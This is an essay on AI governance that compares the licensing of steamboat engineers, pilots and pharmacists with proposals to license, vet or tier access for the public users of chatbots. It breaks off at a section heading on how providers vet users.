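# Safety design when any member of the public can be the operator

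## What a licensed operator does for safety, and what plain-language control changes

A licensed operator is someone the law allows to run a hazardous machine or supply a hazardous product because they have shown they know how. Licensed operators and better engineering have both helped make steam boilers, aircraft and prescription medicines safer. General-purpose AI has no equivalent. Systems such as ChatGPT will attempt almost any task described in words, so anyone who can type or talk can direct them without training, a test or a licence.

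A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might want to know whether she can also take ibuprofen, a painkiller she has just been prescribed. Together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. At a US pharmacy she may not need to ask. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prospective drug review* requires a check for harmful interactions, wrong doses, allergies, duplicate drugs and signs of abuse before the pharmacy fills any prescription. The pharmacist must also offer to talk the patient through the medicine, and must make a reasonable effort to keep a profile of the patient's illnesses, allergies and other drugs. The regulation covers patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but Drug Topics, a trade magazine, reports that these rules now generally apply to all patients.

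If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets an answer in seconds, probably with a warning, since the interaction is well known. But the chatbot has only what she tells it. If she forgets to mention the aspirin she takes every morning, there may be no profile that lists it.

### The jobs of an operator

The pharmacist in this example knows the procedure, notices when something is abnormal and can refuse an improper request. An inspector can also identify her, she can lose her licence, and she has a duty to answer for the result. These last three make her accountable and don't depend on what she knows, though people tend to group all six under "expertise".

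Boiler engineers do the same jobs on a machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Stationary Engineers and Boiler Operators* lists reading gauges, checking safety devices and keeping logs among their duties, and notes that only some US states and cities require a licence. Massachusetts requires one, and its official log, the Massachusetts Boiler & Pressure Vessel Inspection Division's *Massachusetts Engineer's State Record Book on Steam Boilers*, has a space for the chief engineer to sign every day and spaces for the engineer's licence number, home address and home phone number. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Suspension, revocation, loss or destruction of certificates or licenses; fee*, an engineer loses the licence, temporarily or permanently, for "incompetence or untrustworthiness".

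Pilots have wider authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. The same code's *Civil aircraft airworthiness* leaves the pilot to decide whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe flight, and requires the pilot to end the flight if it no longer is. Pharmacists share responsibility with the prescriber for controlled substances, drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people abuse them. The code's *Purpose of issue of prescription* holds the prescriber responsible and puts a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist who fills the prescription. According to Pharmacy Times, a pharmacist who doubts a prescription may call the prescriber, and sometimes knows things the prescriber doesn't, such as a patient's habit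 of altering prescriptions.

The last column of the table below depends on where the AI runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model.

| Job | Boiler engineer | Pilot | Pharmacist | Member of the public using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the procedure | The engineer, after an examination | The pilot, after written and flight tests | The pharmacist, after a degree and a licensing examination | The model supplies it; the user needs none |
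| Notices abnormal conditions | The engineer, with gauges and automatic shut-down devices | The pilot, before and during the flight | The pharmacist, from the prescription and the patient's profile | The user, if they can recognise the problem; the model, from what the user provides |
| Refuses improper requests | The engineer, by keeping to the allowed pressure | The pilot, who has final authority | The pharmacist, after checking with the prescriber | A hosted model and its provider's filters; on an open-weight model, whatever refusals its user leaves in place |
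| Can be identified | Yes, from the signed daily log | Yes, from the pilot's certificate | Yes, from the state licence | Sometimes, from an account with the provider; often not with an open-weight model |
| Can lose the licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No licence exists; a provider can close an account |
| Answers for the result | The engineer; the plant's owner must also make sure a licensed person is in charge | The pilot in command | The pharmacist and the prescriber | Unsettled between user and provider |

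The same name recurs in the first three columns, and that matters at least as much as any single row. The person who notices the trouble also has the power to stop, and their livelihood depends on stopping in time. In the last column, the model has the most medical information but no licence to lose, and the person who will bleed if the answer is wrong may not know what to look for.

### Accidents, misuse and the ways to prevent them

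An operator is the person who directs a machine while it works. Some AI companies use the word for a business that builds a product on their model, which often causes confusion.

An accident is harm that the person using the machine did not intend. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists advice to eat sodium bromide instead of table salt among the known failures of chatbots. Sodium bromide is toxic when eaten repeatedly, and a person who follows the advice in good faith and falls ill has had an accident.

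Misuse is using a machine to cause harm on purpose. (The legal phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is wider and also covers predictable mistakes.) Someone who asks how warfarin and ibuprofen interact because they want to poison a relative is misusing the chatbot, even though the question may match the patient's word for word. A pharmacist who has known the family for years has at least some chance of telling the two apart. Some misuse is also prevented by a skill barrier, which no regulator had to design: the harmful act needs knowledge or practice that few people have.

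A competence licence is legal permission to operate something, given after proof of knowledge or skill. In the Massachusetts General Laws, *Engineers and Firemen; Examinations; Appeal* (2022) requires would-be boiler engineers to take a written and then an oral examination. Under *Classes of Licenses and Work Permitted; License Renewal; Continuing Education* (2020), the state grants licences "according to the competence of the applicant", and only a first-class engineer's licence allows its holder to take charge of every steam plant.

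Vetting checks who someone is, whom they work for and why they want access, but not how skilled they are. A chemical supplier vets a buyer by confirming the buyer's name, employer and purpose before shipping a poison. Vetting may stop a skilled poisoner who would pass an examination, but it may also admit a well-meaning person who would fail one. The Massachusetts grounds for taking away a licence cover both kinds of people.

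Foolproof design keeps a machine safe when its user is untrained, careless or mistaken. For example, the Massachusetts General Court's *Necessity of licenses for engineers and firemen; exceptions* does not require a licensed engineer for a boiler fitted with an approved device that limits the pressure to 15 pounds per square inch. The device can replace the engineer because most of a boiler's danger comes from high pressure, which a device can limit. The equivalent quantity to limit in a machine that takes any request is much less obvious.

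### What ordinary language removes and what it leaves

For most of the history of computing, getting a machine to do something new meant learning its controls, writing code or following somebody's procedure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains that the older, single-purpose AI that police forces bought, such as face matching, needed labelled data, an established method and specialist engineers. These systems were slow and expensive to build, so there were few enough for auditors and regulators to keep up with. People building a system for one task also had to define the task and measure how often the system got it wrong. With a general-purpose model, as Relins and Birks put it, the cost of a new application is "the cost of writing a prompt". People can create one without first defining the task or measuring errors.

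Plain-language control also involves far more people. Boiler operators and stationary engineers held about 33,300 jobs in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those who enter through an apprenticeship usually spend four years and 8,000 hours on the job. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. No examining board could put hundreds of millions of people through anything like an apprenticeship, though the comparison with boilers is a little unfair because most of what people ask a chatbot could not hurt anyone.

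When a system is controlled in plain language, someone still has to choose the goal. The woman with the two prescriptions decides that she wants her pain treated, how much risk she will accept, and whether to ask at all. Someone also has to judge the result, at least when a wrong answer would matter. Relins and Birks think this is close to hopeless for the kind of analysis that police forces now want from AI. To spot an error in a long, fluent document, a reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out independently, and a reviewer who can do that hardly needed the AI.

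That argument seems right about some tasks but too strong as a general rule. Checking an answer often takes less work than producing one. The patient can read the leaflet in the box or ring the pharmacy in a few minutes. But she has to suspect a mistake first, and a fluent wrong answer gives her no reason to. Recent evidence suggests that AI answers about medicines do warrant suspicion, though perhaps less than the worst stories imply. Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots 'insufficient' source for meds info*, reports a study that rated Copilot's and Gemini's answers to clinical questions about medicines as "typically suboptimal", with most at low risk of harming a patient. AI built specifically to detect drug interactions is still at an "early stage" of readiness for use, according to a review that Paola (2026) covers in *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'*. As the title indicates,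 such AI needs information about the individual patient, which a pharmacist has in the patient's profile.

Tools for professionals also fail. The UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes errors in the answers of one called OpenEvidence, among them a dangerously high dose of a drug. Pharmacy researchers caught that dose because they knew roughly what the number should be. A patient who read the same answer would have seen a number. (How well untrained people do when they have to make such judgments is a question for user studies.)

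### A vanished role or a divided one

A chatbot still has an operator, because the person typing the question directs the machine while it works, but that person no longer has to be qualified. Some people conclude that the operator has disappeared, and the more serious version of their claim is that the operator's jobs now go undone. A rival reading is that the jobs still get done, but are divided among the user, the model and the provider.

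OpenAI's health feature is a fair test because the company describes who does what. ChatGPT can draw on a user's medical records, and OpenAI trains its models to ask for missing context and to recognise when someone needs professional care. Hundreds of physicians help the company write realistic scenarios and the standards for a good answer, and physicians tested the feature before release. OpenAI deliberately leaves the rest to the user, who decides whether to connect her records, corrects them when they are out of date (a medicine may stay on the list after she has stopped taking it) and verifies important information. But keeping the list of medicines up to date was the pharmacist's job, and it now falls to someone with no training in which omissions matter. By default, ChatGPT also shows a permission prompt before it uses the records, though the user can switch these prompts off by choosing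 to always allow access.

People and automatic devices shared the operation of machines before AI. Massachusetts divides boiler monitoring between them according to the plant's total horsepower. From 9 to 250 horsepower, a licensed engineer must stay in the building and automatic devices must be able to shut the boiler down. From 251 to 500, the law also requires a remote monitoring station that can itself shut the boiler down, and four to six inspections a shift. Above 500, a licensed operator must be present the whole time. Engineers have drawn up general scales of this kind for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles.

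*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering. It gives the user five possible roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, an operator is in charge of long-term planning and the agent helps on demand. An approver is needed only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem at that level. An observer has activity logs but can step in only by using an emergency off switch. At this level, the claim that the operator has vanished is nearly true, since nobody directs the agent while it works.

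"Divided" is the better description for the hosted chatbots that most people use, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the split between user, model and provider comes mostly from product design and can change with the next release. Massachusetts law, by contrast, states who must watch a boiler of a given size and how often. A provider can close a user's account, but this isn't really equivalent to revoking an operator's licence, because the user can open an account elsewhere. With an open-weight model, there may be no provider involved, which leaves the user responsible for every job the model does not do. Rosenbacke and colleagues also treat the AI and its user as one unit of "machine and operator", but they draw a stricter lesson, arguing that cars became truly safe only once society insisted on trained drivers. They offer no accident figures to test that claim, although such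 figures could do so.

### Four answers

Four main proposals address the missing licence. The first is to license or vet the people who use AI, at least for its more dangerous abilities, so that they must prove their competence or show who they are and why they want access. The second is to make the machine foolproof, as the pressure-limiting device does for a boiler, so that an untrained user can do little harm. The third is to keep a professional between the user and the AI, as a pharmacist stands between the patient and the drug. The fourth is to leave use open to everyone and strengthen society's defences, so that mistakes and attacks cause less damage.

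## Licensing the operator: boilers, aircraft and medicines

The case for licensing starts from the fact that people run dangerous machines badly even when their own lives are at stake. In December 1850 two boilers of the steamboat *Knoxville* exploded at a New Orleans wharf and threw the boat's iron safe over two neighbouring boats. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes Thomas Haldeman, a captain moored nearby, who was especially galled that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had turned away a boy who came aboard earlier that day selling a pamphlet on the causes of explosions. The engineer had said that he understood his business.

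No federal law had ever required that engineer to prove it. In a report to the U.S. Congress, a committee had already recorded the usual defence of this arrangement, which was that masters, pilots and engineers, "having their own lives at stake", needed no legal penalties to keep them careful. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that the engineer recognises the danger he is in.

### Steamboat engineers, before and after the licence

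On early western river steamboats, the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time. The water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal, and the weakened boiler could burst, which is why most explosions happened at or near docks. Engineers knew that low water and explosions went together but not why. Some had served apprenticeships of only three months, and critics routinely called them negligent or drunk. The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions in the United States between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 people killed, according to an essay by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

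Congress first acted in July 1838, three months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* required owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but set no examination or licence for them. It relied on punishment instead. An engineer whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise, but few victims sued. Inspectors had to look at each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria, and their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner. Langlois and colleagues describe the resulting inspections as often "perfunctory when not fraudulent".

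The second law, of August 1852, introduced licences for every engineer and pilot on a passenger steamer. Captains did not need one, and the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* dates their licences to an act of 1871. A board of two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, examined each would-be engineer and had to satisfy itself about his "character, habits of life, knowledge, and experience". The board was therefore vetting his character as well as testing his competence. Successful engineers received a certificate valid for one year. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* describes it as a single page that gave the engineer's class and carried both inspectors' signatures.

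The licensed engineer also gained something close to a right of refusal. If the engineer on watch on a river steamer thought that a fault in the machinery made it unsafe to go on, or the pilot thought so because of fog or darkness, the boat had to anchor or moor. The captain could overrule them, but then he and the owners had to pay for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful they had been. The engineer's objection was enough to create this liability, even if he failed to persuade the captain. But under a law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1866, licensed engineers and pilots who wrongfully refused to serve forfeited money and lost their licences.

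An engineer could lose the licence for negligence, lack of skill or inattention, for hiding defects from the inspectors, or for failing to report a serious accident. The inspectors could summon witnesses and hear them under oath, and they had to suspend or revoke the licence immediately if the engineer's incompetence or misconduct had put life in danger. He had 30 days to appeal. Customs officers sent one another the names of everyone whose licence the inspectors had granted, refused, suspended or revoked, which made it harder for him to start again in another port. Anyone who employed an unlicensed engineer, or worked as one, forfeited $100 for each offence.

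Steamboat owners had lobbied for the licensing clause. Langlois and colleagues suggest that it shifted some of the cost of training onto the government and the engineers, and may have removed owners' temptation to undercut each other by hiring cheap, unqualified workers. The second effect is probably the best economic argument for licensing, because a careful owner cannot prevent such undercutting alone.

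Langlois and colleagues assembled yearly accident rates for the western rivers, which the table averages over three periods. The rates are per billion person-miles, where one person-mile is one person carried one mile.

| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until the last months | 34.2 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 1838 law: inspections, no licences for engineers | 9.3 | 88 |
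| 1853–1860 | 1852 law: licences, pressure tests, salaried inspectors | 2.3 | 28 |

The drop in the last row, which followed the 1852 law, was about as steep as the earlier one. The explosion rate dropped by about 73% from the first period to the second and by about 75% from the second to the third, and the death rate dropped by about 69% each time. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore give the 1838 law, which tested nobody, about as much credit as the 1852 law, which licensed every engineer on a passenger boat.

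Langlois and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the long downward trend, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. In this model, the 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law had a large one. They calculate that if the earlier trend had continued, the boats would have averaged about 6.5 explosions per billion person-miles from 1853 to 1860. The actual average was below 2.5. The gap between the two rates fell from a peak of about 7.3 in 1853 to about 1.6 by 1860, so the law may have brought forward some improvement that was coming anyway.

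People at the time found the effect hard to see. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained within the law's first year that a great number of accidents had happened since it took effect, yet in 1853 boiler explosions on the western rivers killed fewer people per mile than in any other year of the series. The series also makes the law look better because it ends before the *Sultana* disaster of 1865, when the law had required licensed engineers and pilots for over a decade. The *Sultana*, certified to carry 376 passengers, set out with about 2,300 people aboard, many of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. Its boiler exploded, and more than 1,500 people died.

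### Devices that the crew could defeat

Engineers had tried to make boilers safe without relying on the crew. They fitted safety valves, which release steam when the pressure gets too high, and fusible plugs, pieces of soft metal that melt and let the steam out when the boiler overheats. Explosions still kept increasing, and Leveson gives two reasons. The designers did not properly understand what went on inside a boiler, so they partly guessed at the causes they were guarding against. They also assumed that owners and operators would behave "rationally, conscientiously, and capably", but these people had little training and earned more by overriding the devices. After an accident, critics mostly blamed the owner or operator, and rarely the engineer who had designed the boiler.

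Leveson, writing about software, describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose designers removed the usual hardware safety interlocks because they trusted the program that replaced them. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses. She also describes screens that ask an operator to check data and press a key to confirm it. After a long run without errors, the operator gets into the habit of pressing the key several times in quick succession. Her argument supports training the operator, but she thinks the designer needs at least as much attention. She points out that many US government standards require a licensed engineer on a critical project, while no similar requirement exists for the project's software engineers.

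The 1852 law led to a conflict between a safety device and the engineers who operated the boilers. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, had perfected a "safety guard" that used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of an unsafe condition in the boiler. By 1855, according to Bernhardt, the Treasury Department had put it on hundreds of steamboats. Officials wanted it as protection against careless or incompetent engineers, including those their own inspectors had just licensed. The engineers called it "humbug" and an "intolerable nuisance", felt that it took away their control over their machinery, and had forced its removal from the boats by the early 1860s. It's hard to take a side, because the engineers were defending their status, but the guard apparently did not work well and they had to work with it.

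### British boilers without licensed attendants

Britain had the same problem in its factories but mostly did not respond by licensing anybody. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a factory inspector who knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Recorded deaths from land-boiler explosions rose from 77 in the 1830s to 710 in the 1860s, faster than steam power grew. Coroners' juries seldom understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. People who looked for someone to blame usually blamed the stoker.

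Private inspection came first. In 1855 a group of Manchester steam users founded an association that inspected its members' boilers for an annual subscription, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. Insurance companies soon offered cover and inspection together. But inspection was voluntary. By one estimate, independent inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870, and the owners who signed up may well have been the careful ones. An insurer who found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down, and some owners kept using boilers that their insurers had refused to cover.

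From 1875 the Trades Union Congress repeatedly called for the government to examine and certify boiler attendants, arguing that inspecting the boiler did nothing about a negligent attendant. The unions said that employers opposed the idea because certified attendants would cost more, and that insurers feared selling fewer policies. Parliament instead passed the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which let the Board of Trade, a government department, investigate explosions whether or not anyone had died. The Commons voted down an amendment that would have required certificates, and further bills failed during the 1880s. Attendants of British factory boilers still needed no licence in 1890, where Bartrip's account of the legislation ends.

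Deaths from boiler explosions in Britain still fell, from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1885, although the country was using far more boilers by then. Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain and lists many possible causes, including mild steel in place of wrought iron, machine riveting, private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. By 1905, according to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. This comparison does not isolate the effect of licensing, because the federal licence covered steamboats and most American boilers were on land. But it is some evidence that deaths could fall without anyone examining the attendants.

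### Pilots

Aviation has the most demanding of the three regimes. Flying an aircraft in the United States requires a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), except for a few very light craft, and there are several grades of certificate. A private pilot must be at least 17, must normally have flown at least 40 hours, and must pass a written test, then an oral and a flight test with an examiner. An airline captain needs the highest grade, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying.

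A pilot's certificate is much more specific about the machine than a steamboat engineer's, which stated a class. The pilot's certificate carries ratings for broad kinds of aircraft, such as single-engine aeroplanes or helicopters, and to command a jet or any large aircraft, a pilot also needs a rating for that particular type. Someone with twenty years on the Boeing 737 cannot command an Airbus A320 without further training and another test.

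Testing continues after a pilot is licensed. Pilots must normally fly with an instructor for a review every two years, and a pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days may not carry passengers. Airline captains must show at least once a year, usually in a simulator, that they can still handle emergencies. Unlike a diploma, these rules allow for skill decaying over time, which seems sensible for a job in which dangerous situations rarely arise.

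Because captains have final authority, they can refuse to depart with a faulty instrument or into a storm, regardless of the airline's schedule. In an in-flight emergency, they may break any flight rule to the extent the emergency requires. At US airlines, a licensed dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility for releasing the flight, so either the captain or the dispatcher can stop it. An airline manager cannot overrule them in the way that the owner of a river steamer could overrule the engineer and bear the consequences.

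The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate, and the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. If inspectors doubt a pilot's competence, they can require a retest. Pilots also need a medical certificate, so they can lose the right to fly without having done anything wrong.

### Pharmacists

Licensing works differently for medicines because the patient, who takes them at home unsupervised, has no licence. The law instead controls who can supply them.

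For years American manufacturers largely decided for themselves which of their medicines needed a prescription, and one company might restrict a drug that another sold freely. Congress set a legal standard in 1951 with the Durham–Humphrey Amendment. A drug needs a prescription if it is habit-forming, if its toxicity or the way people have to use it makes it unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision, or if the government approved it for prescription use only. Other drugs can be sold without one, with directions that an ordinary buyer can follow. The test is therefore whether a layperson could use the drug safely with only the label for help. A pharmacist who dispenses a prescription drug without a prescription breaks federal law.

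A patient therefore needs the approval of two licensed people to get the drug. The doctor diagnoses the illness and chooses the treatment. The pharmacist checks that choice and can decline to fill the prescription if the doctor's explanation isn't convincing. For controlled substances, the pharmacist must refuse an order that has no legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist who knowingly fills one is liable to penalties, along with the doctor who wrote it. State pharmacy and medical boards can also suspend or revoke their licences.

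This arrangement catches a mistake only if the second person is willing to contradict the first. Neither it nor any licence stops a patient from doubling the dose at home, though a label or a safer drug might.

### Who gets the credit

It is very difficult to show that licensing caused the apparent success of any of the three regimes. Besides licensing, the 1852 steamboat law required a yearly test in which inspectors pumped water into each boiler to one and a half times its working pressure. It also required stamped iron plates of known quality, a reliable supply of water to the boilers, and safety valves, one of which the inspectors could put out of the crew's reach. The licensing provisions took effect on the day the law passed, and the rest followed on the western rivers four months later, on 1 January 1853, which is too short a gap for yearly accident figures to separate their effects.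 Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests, but this is their judgement about boilers rather than a statistical result, because their model has a single term for the whole law.

Other things were changing too. Shortly before 1852, steamboats had adopted a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boilers at the dock, which removed the most common cause of explosions. Engineers had started to use glass gauges that showed the water level directly. In 1849 the government had printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode, which drew on experiments from the 1830s that few engineers had heard of. The report may also have mattered for licensing, since examiners could only test engineers on what was already known.

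The other two regimes are just as tangled. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, which brought in federal licences for American pilots, also brought in inspection of aircraft and rules for air traffic. By the time Congress settled which drugs needed a prescription, manufacturers had already had to give the government evidence of a new drug's safety for thirteen years. (Driving licences offer better data, because people have studied them separately from the safety of cars.)

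A defender of licensing can fairly reply that licences, pressure tests and inspections were meant to work together. The 1852 law required licensed engineers to help the inspectors, point out defects in the boat and report serious accidents, and took away the licence of anyone who didn't. An engineer saw the boiler every day, far more often than an inspector who visited once a year, and the threat to his licence gave him a reason to speak up even though the owner paid his wages. If that is right, licensing deserves some of the credit for what the tests and inspections achieved. The British record still suggests that a country could make boilers much safer without licensing engineers.

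### The conditions that licensing needed

The steamboat licence depended on there being few people to examine, so nothing similar could cover everyone who uses a chatbot. The law put two inspectors in each of 25 customs districts and nine supervisors above them, so 59 people could examine and discipline every engineer and pilot on the passenger steamers and inspect the boats. Their quality still mattered a great deal. A complaint in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* alleged that a new administration had replaced some of the best supervisors with people who knew nothing about the business.

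An examination is also more useful when the job stays the same. The western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so what an engineer learned for the examination in 1853 was still true when he renewed his certificate in 1854. Pilots need a new rating for a new type of aircraft, which is workable because new types arrive slowly. A similar rule would be hard to apply to chatbots, because a provider can replace the underlying model overnight.

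Licensing also requires that officials be able to find the machine. Steamboats had to call at ports and display their inspection certificates where passengers could read them. Aircraft land at airports, and pharmacies have street addresses. Somebody also has to be close enough to notice a bad operator, whether an employer who would be fined for hiring one or an inspector who might walk in.

American boilers on land show what happened without these conditions. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* estimated that there were hundreds of them for every one on the water, many in the charge of men "utterly unfit for the work". An article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes counted 157 reported explosions in cities and towns from 1886 to 1896 and 1,985 in country districts, although the cities had far more steam power. The country boilers drove farm machinery, sawmills and oil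 wells, and many were portable. Distance from an inspector was surely not the only reason they blew up so often, since a boiler hauled from farm to farm gets rough use. But legislators kept rejecting inspection bills because of the hardship to the people who bought and used these boilers, and according to the article, the fiercest opposition came from those who needed inspection most.

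## Licensing or vetting the people who use AI

A rule for AI users would be easier to enforce in one respect than a rule for farm boilers, because the provider of a hosted model can turn a user away before the first question, without an inspector having to find the machine. Some kind of check is therefore practical, but people disagree about what to check. Some want users to prove that they have learned to use AI safely, as drivers must. The companies that sell AI mostly ask who the user is and what they want it for, and only before unlocking a few dangerous abilities.

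### A driver's licence for AI

Under one proposal, anyone who wants to use an advanced AI system would first need an "AI driver's licence". To get one, they would spend roughly five to twelve hours taking an online course on ethics and safety, passing a test and showing valid identification. The licence would be cheap and would last for life unless new models made the training out of date. The proposal's supporters estimate that a British driving licence, by comparison, takes three to six months and costs about $2,000.

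An international body such as ISO, which publishes technical standards for products like medical devices, would set the syllabus so that each country did not have to write its own. Independent organisations would teach the course and issue the licences. AI providers would have to check that every user held a licence, and governments would audit both the providers and the licensing organisations. Users and providers who broke the rules would face penalties, and so would anyone who issued a licence falsely.

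An issuer that depends on fees has a reason to make its test easy, just as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a reason to pass the boats whose owners paid them. Supporters expect the cheapest and most convenient issuers to attract the most customers and count this as an advantage, but the incentive to make tests easy makes it look more like a weakness. Government audits could keep issuers from lowering their standards, but only if the auditors were good.

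Supporters suggest using the high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act to define "advanced". That category depends mostly on what people use a system for, with stricter rules in fields such as health care, transport and law enforcement. It suits software built for one job, but a general-purpose chatbot has many uses. The chatbot is low-risk when someone asks for a birthday poem, and may be high-risk when a hospital uses the same model to prioritise emergency patients. The chatbot's provider would have to demand a licence from everybody or guess each user's purpose from the request.

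The licence has two main targets, deliberate misuse and accidents inside organisations. Against misuse the test probably adds very little, because someone planning a crime can sit through a five-hour course like anyone else. The identity check might do more, since it leaves a name for the police to find. Supporters decided against background checks, which they thought would be slow, costly and unpopular. (A Swiss firearms permit works the other way round: applicants need a clean record but no training.)

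Some evidence suggests that skill is the wrong thing to test for to stop attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking a risk score from 0 to 100. An account holder's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match), so an examination would have been a poor way to pick out the worst of them. But Anthropic had already caught all 832, so we can't tell from them how attackers' skills compare with those of honest users.

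The case for the licence is stronger for accidents. Five hours is plenty of time to teach a few habits, such as telling a chatbot about every medicine you take, checking a dose against the leaflet, and not giving an agent a password it doesn't need. The woman on warfarin might have remembered to mention her morning aspirin if she had learned in a course that the chatbot had no information about her beyond what she typed. Driving tests offer the closest evidence on whether such lessons change what people do months later.

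This one licence would cover medical questions, tax returns and computer code, whereas a pilot needs a new rating to command a different type of jet. Supporters considered separate classes and rejected them, partly because kinds of AI come and go too quickly. They also cite research on gun laws which found that rules about who may own a gun work better than rules about which guns they may own. But that research is about dangerous people, and provides little evidence about whether someone competent in one field is competent in another. It would be better to treat the licence as a minimum and leave specialised work to existing professional licences, just as a driving test doesn't qualify anyone to deliver explosives. The licence would still be useful, but it wouldn't help a layperson recognise a wrong dose.

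The test would also go out of date quickly. Its supporters were writing when GPT-4o was about the best model available, and a sensible course then would have concentrated on checking answers. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), models could work on their own for hours or even days, so users also needed to know what to let an agent do unsupervised. Unlike a driving examiner, a provider could respond overnight by showing each user a short lesson whenever it changed the model. But people might click through the lesson as automatically as operators click through confirmation screens.

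Licensing would also burden users. If the licence covered all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, even the five-hour version would take 6 billion hours of study. Free courses would not help people who lack identification, read poorly or have no spare time, and some of them turn to a chatbot because they can't easily see a doctor. The obvious remedy is to require checks only for systems or abilities that could do serious damage.

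### Access that narrows as models get stronger

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers, each with its own access rules. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone could download or use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, would require users to register, prove their identity and accept terms of use, with stricter conditions for stronger systems. Tier 3 contains systems at or near the frontier of what AI can do. Only vetted organisations could use these, and only for approved purposes. The provider would log their use and could cut off their access.

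Regulators would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales and apply the highest rating:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, usage and safety)

The capability scale includes the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. The autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer prompts to those that can acquire resources or start further agents by themselves. The consequences scale depends on where the system is used, so a system that controls a power grid rates higher than an equally capable one that doesn't. The last scale covers the developer's declared purpose and the evidence that the system is safe. The highest rating on any scale determines the tier, so a developer cannot get a powerful agent into Tier 1 by declaring that it is for homework help.

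Toh and Jain also state the principle mathematically. They measure breadth of access from 0, for nobody, to 1, for anonymous downloading by anyone, and require it to stay at or below a limit. The limit must never rise as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and must never fall as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a ceiling above which nobody should build or use the system. They suggest setting the limit at the widest access that keeps the expected risk within a tolerance chosen by the regulator. They don't specify how to calculate that risk, so the formula gives the direction in which the limit should move, but regulators must decide how strict to make it.

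Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or similar independent bodies assign the tiers, using criteria published by an international standards body. This would take the decision away from companies with a product to sell. However, the best chatbots on general sale are at or near the frontier, so under a literal reading of Tier 3, only vetted organisations could use systems that hundreds of millions of people already use. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the frontier concentrates capability in fewer hands, and hope that a broad Tier 2 will reduce this effect. They also accept that some developers will publish open-weight models regardless, and checks on users of hosted models don't cover those copies.

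### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet users

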